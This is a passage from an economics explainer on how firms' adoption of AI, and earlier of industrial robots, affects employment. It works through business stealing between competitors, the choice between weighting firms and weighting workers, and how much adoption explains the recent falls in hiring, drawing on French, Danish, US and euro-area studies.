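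The error can also exaggerate job losses. Suppose an adopter stops replacing people who leave and shrinks from 100 workers to 90, while a comparison firm hires six people the adopter would have hired and grows from 100 to 106. The estimated effect is −16 percentage points, but the two firms together have lost only four workers, or 2 percent. In the June version of the Danish study, Bonin and colleagues reported that employment at firms that never adopted AI had developed positively, as would happen if workers or customers were moving to them. The same could have happened in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, where adopters and non-adopters together employ 38 percent of US programmers. Firms that had reached their contract review and firms still waiting for one probably recruit many of the same people.

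### Robots in French factories

Economists have measured business stealing for an earlier technology, industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. They used a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify 598 firms that had bought robots. These firms were 1 percent of the sample but accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment.

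They first compared robot buyers with other firms in the same industry, adjusting for location, starting size and output per worker. Employment, measured in hours, grew by 0.109 log points (about 11.5 percent) more at the buyers. From this result alone, a researcher might conclude that robots create jobs.

They then calculated how much each firm competed with robot buyers:

competitors' adoption = Σ over industries (share of the firm's sales made in that industry) × (share of the industry's sales made by other firms that bought robots)

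A firm that makes 60 percent of its sales in an industry where robot buyers have 30 percent of the market, and the rest in one where they have 10 percent, scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. The comparison is between firms that share a main industry but sell different amounts in other industries, so a slump that hits the whole main industry cancels out. The table shows the effects on employment in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

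| | Each firm counts equally | Firms weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bought robots itself | +0.106 (0.020) | +0.035 (0.022) |
| Competitors' adoption, from none to all | −0.105 (0.047) | −0.250 (0.107) |

When firms are weighted by employment, a firm lost about 2.5 percent of its employment for every 10-point rise in its competitors' adoption. The researchers combined the two rows to estimate the effect on a whole industry when firms with 20 percent of its employment buy robots. The buyers' own growth adds 0.7 percent to the industry's employment (0.035 × 0.20) and losses at competitors remove 3.9 percent, so the industry's employment falls by 3.2 percent.

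The net figure is less certain than the losses at competitors. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 6.6 percent to a rise of 0.2 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues had no instrumental variable, so firms that sold into markets with many robots may have been losing those markets anyway. Their calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries.

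These results are about robots, and AI could produce more or less business stealing. Few French manufacturers bought robots, so a buyer usually gained an advantage over its rivals. When most firms in an industry subscribe to similar chatbots, none gains much of an advantage. If this reasoning is right, the earliest AI adopters should have taken the most business from rivals, and those are the firms that most employment studies follow.

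### The missing estimate for AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how AI adoption affects competitors' employment. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes testing whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when their rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed, but its firms are simulated, so it has no result for real competitors. Raymond and Dillon say that business stealing could make the market-wide effect of coding assistants more negative than their estimates, but they don't test for it.

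One indirect approach is to study whole industries. If adopters only took jobs from domestic rivals in the same industry, industries that used more AI wouldn't grow faster than others. Babina and colleagues, who found that US companies grew when they hired AI specialists in the 2010s, also found growth at the industry level. That is some evidence against pure business stealing, at least for the AI of that period.

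An article on interest.co.nz describes research with economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that uses a Gallup survey of workers to study recent AI use. When the share of workers using AI at least several times a week was one percentage point higher in a state and industry, employment was 0.2 to 0.4 percent higher and real output 0.1 to 0.2 percent higher. These figures are hard to interpret as an effect of AI, because they imply that output per worker was slightly lower where people used AI more. Workers in expanding industries may be more likely to use AI. A state could also gain jobs that firms in other states lose.

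### Counting firms or counting workers

Even without business stealing, the effect on the average adopting firm can differ greatly from the effect on total jobs at those firms. In the Ramp payment data, Kharazian and colleagues found job gains only at heavy AI spenders, which were much smaller firms than the light spenders, as the following illustration shows.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
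|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 26.7 | 193.4 |
| Workers | about 44,400 | about 767,600 |
| Share of all adopters' workers | 5% | 95% |
| Estimated effect | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| Implied change in jobs | +4,500 | −4,600 |

The average adopting firm grew by 2.6 percent, but employment at all adopters together hardly changed. The first estimate weights each firm equally, and the second weights each worker equally.

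This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies each estimate equally to the large and small firms within a group, which is not how Kharazian and colleagues estimated them. It also ignores the margin of error. The 95 percent interval for light spenders runs from about −3.7 to +2.6 percent, or from 28,000 jobs lost to 20,000 gained. The total gain at the heavy spenders is small by comparison. Kharazian and colleagues write that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss", but their data can't rule out a 3 percent fall in employment at the light spenders, which employ 95 percent of adopters' workers.

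Business stealing would be hard to see in these data. The firms that never adopted AI had about 1.65 million workers. If the heavy spenders had taken all 4,500 of their extra jobs from those firms, employment there would have fallen by 0.3 percent, too little to notice. Kharazian's observation that other firms showed no broad losses is therefore weak evidence that the growth was new employment.

The choice of weights also affects results in other studies. Weighting firms by employment reduced the growth advantage of French robot buyers from 0.109 to 0.054 log points. Gan studied occupations that mostly produce first versions of work, such as drafts or code, rather than check it. Between 2022 and 2025, these occupations shrank faster in US sectors where a larger share of firms had used AI in 2017. The pattern disappeared when Gan instead measured adoption by the share of employment at AI-using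 firms.

### Small firms and large firms

The studies also differ in which size of firm grows or shrinks.

| Study | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues, US | Heavy spenders, averaging 27 workers: headcount +10% | Light spenders, averaging 193 workers: no significant change |
| Lebastard and Sondermann, euro area | Intensive users more likely to take on staff | No effect |
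| Bonin and colleagues, Denmark | Under 100 full-time staff: about 15% below trend by late 2025 | On trend |
| Raymond and Dillon, Americas and Europe | Not studied | Averaging 8,284 workers: hiring of junior software engineers about −40%, interval −72% to +1%; no detectable change in technical headcount |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Under 500 workers: finance chiefs expect slightly under +0.1% in 2026 | 500 or more: finance chiefs expect −0.7% |

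The results for larger firms are mostly compatible. Copilot customers hired fewer junior programmers, but Raymond and Dillon calculate that the drop in hiring equaled less than 0.2 percent of a firm's total workforce per quarter. Larger Danish adopters kept their total employment on trend while moving jobs out of the occupations most exposed to AI. Finance chiefs at large firms expect employment to fall by 0.7 percent, which would be too small for any of these studies to detect. Large firms may therefore be changing whom they hire well before their headcount visibly falls.

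The results for small firms do conflict, most likely because the firms are so different. Of the heavy spenders in the US, 64 percent were in information, finance or professional services, and their average salary was about $126,000. Many were probably start-ups with a tiny share of a large market. A software company with 27 workers can double its sales without running out of customers, so its volume of work can grow faster than its output per worker. The Danish survey covers a much broader range of businesses. An accountancy firm with 27 workers and a stable list of clients gets little extra work when AI speeds up its bookkeeping, so it needs fewer people.

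Selection may also differ by firm size. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports that almost 90 percent of euro-area firms with at least 250 workers use AI, compared with 60 percent of those with fewer than ten. Researchers can therefore infer less about a large firm from its use of AI than about a small one. Small adopters might be ambitious start-ups in one sample and struggling businesses trying to save money in another. The Danish and US studies also used different benchmarks for how fast firms would have grown without AI.

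Business stealing by large firms is a less convincing explanation for the Danish losses. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* found that medium and large European firms gained the most productivity from AI, so they may well have taken customers from smaller ones. But they would probably have taken customers from small firms whether or not those firms used AI, and the Danish shortfall is the difference between small firms that used AI and small firms that didn't.

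Separate estimates for small light spenders and large heavy spenders would help to show whether size or spending matters more in the US data.

### How much adoption explains

Two of the studies estimate how much of a wider fall in employment or hiring comes from adoption. Bonin and colleagues found that employment had fallen in the Danish industries most exposed to AI. In the June version, they measured an industry's exposure as the share of its January 2023 employment at firms that first adopted AI that year. In the September version, they found that about a quarter of the relationship between exposure and employment came from adopters shrinking more than other firms in their industry. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms had adopted AI.

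An invented example with two industries shows how this works.

| | Industry X | Industry Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of employment at adopters | 60% | 20% |
| Change at non-adopters | −4.5% | −1.5% |
| Change at adopters | −7.0% | −4.0% |
| Change in the whole industry | −6.0% | −2.0% |

Adopters do 2.5 points worse than non-adopters in both industries. Industry X does 4 points worse than Industry Y overall, but only 1 of those points comes from its larger share of adopters (0.4 × 2.5). The other 3 points are the gap between non-adopters in the two industries.

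AI could have caused more than a quarter of the decline, because it can also reduce employment at firms that don't use it. A translation agency without AI will shrink if its clients start translating their own documents with a chatbot, and this calculation would count its losses in the other three-quarters. It would do the same with any losses at firms that used AI without reporting it. But the quarter itself might not be an effect of AI, because adopters may have fallen behind for other reasons.

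The Danish researchers found no visible effect on total employment, because the adopters that shrank employ so few people. For example, if those firms employed 2 percent of a country's workers and fell 15 percent below trend, total employment would be only 0.3 percent lower even if nobody they failed to hire found another job. In practice, many of those people probably did find other jobs. Adopters hired fewer young people, but young people's employment rates did not clearly move apart from those of other age groups after the start of 2023. Bonin and colleagues suggest that AI has spread slowly enough, compared with normal job turnover, for other employers to absorb these workers. Signe Krogstrup of the Danish central bank told Xinhua that AI could still reduce total employment, or could raise it by stimulating new businesses and kinds of work.

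Raymond and Dillon did a similar calculation for GitHub Copilot. Among the firms they studied, average technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 16.1. To estimate how many of those hires were lost to Copilot, they used the formula

lost hires = actual hires × (e^(−β) − 1)

where β is the estimated effect of Copilot in log points. The answer depends on which firms they applied their estimates to.

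| Estimate and firms | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a contract review, applied to all firms | 1.7 | 10% |
| Effect of Copilot, only at firms that bought it because of a review | 3.0 | 19% |
| Effect of Copilot, at all firms that bought it | 8.1 | 51% |

The first figure mostly reflects contract reviews, and many firms went through one without buying anything. The second leaves out lost hires at firms that would have bought Copilot even without a review, so it is too low if those firms also cut hiring. Only the third includes every adopter, but it assumes they all responded like the firms that waited for a review. Keen early buyers may have responded more than those firms, or they may have responded less because they used the tool to take on more projects or had an earlier, weaker version of it.

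A rough version of the third calculation shows how uncertain it is. With β at −0.34, a firm with Copilot that made 39.2 hires would have made about 55 without it, a loss of about 16. Roughly half of the firms had Copilot by 2024, so the average loss is about 8 hires, or half of the total fall in hiring. But the 95 percent interval for β runs from −0.948 to 0.088. At the lower bound, Copilot would explain nearly twice the total fall, and at the upper bound it would have slightly increased hiring.

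Raymond and Dillon present the three figures as illustrations and give several other reasons for caution. They estimated Copilot's effect over the year after each firm's review, which doesn't exactly match the calendar years 2022 and 2024. They also weighted all firms equally when estimating the effect, then applied it to numbers of hires, which depend heavily on the largest recruiters. If those firms responded differently from the rest, the shares would change.

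The calculation also leaves out any effect of Copilot on hiring at non-adopters. If other firms in the sample hired a quarter of the people adopters turned away, the net loss in the third row would be about 6 hires instead of 8, and Copilot's share of the fall would drop from 51 to about 38 percent. If some of the engineers found jobs outside the sample, for instance at small software companies, that share wouldn't change, but the effect on total employment would be smaller.
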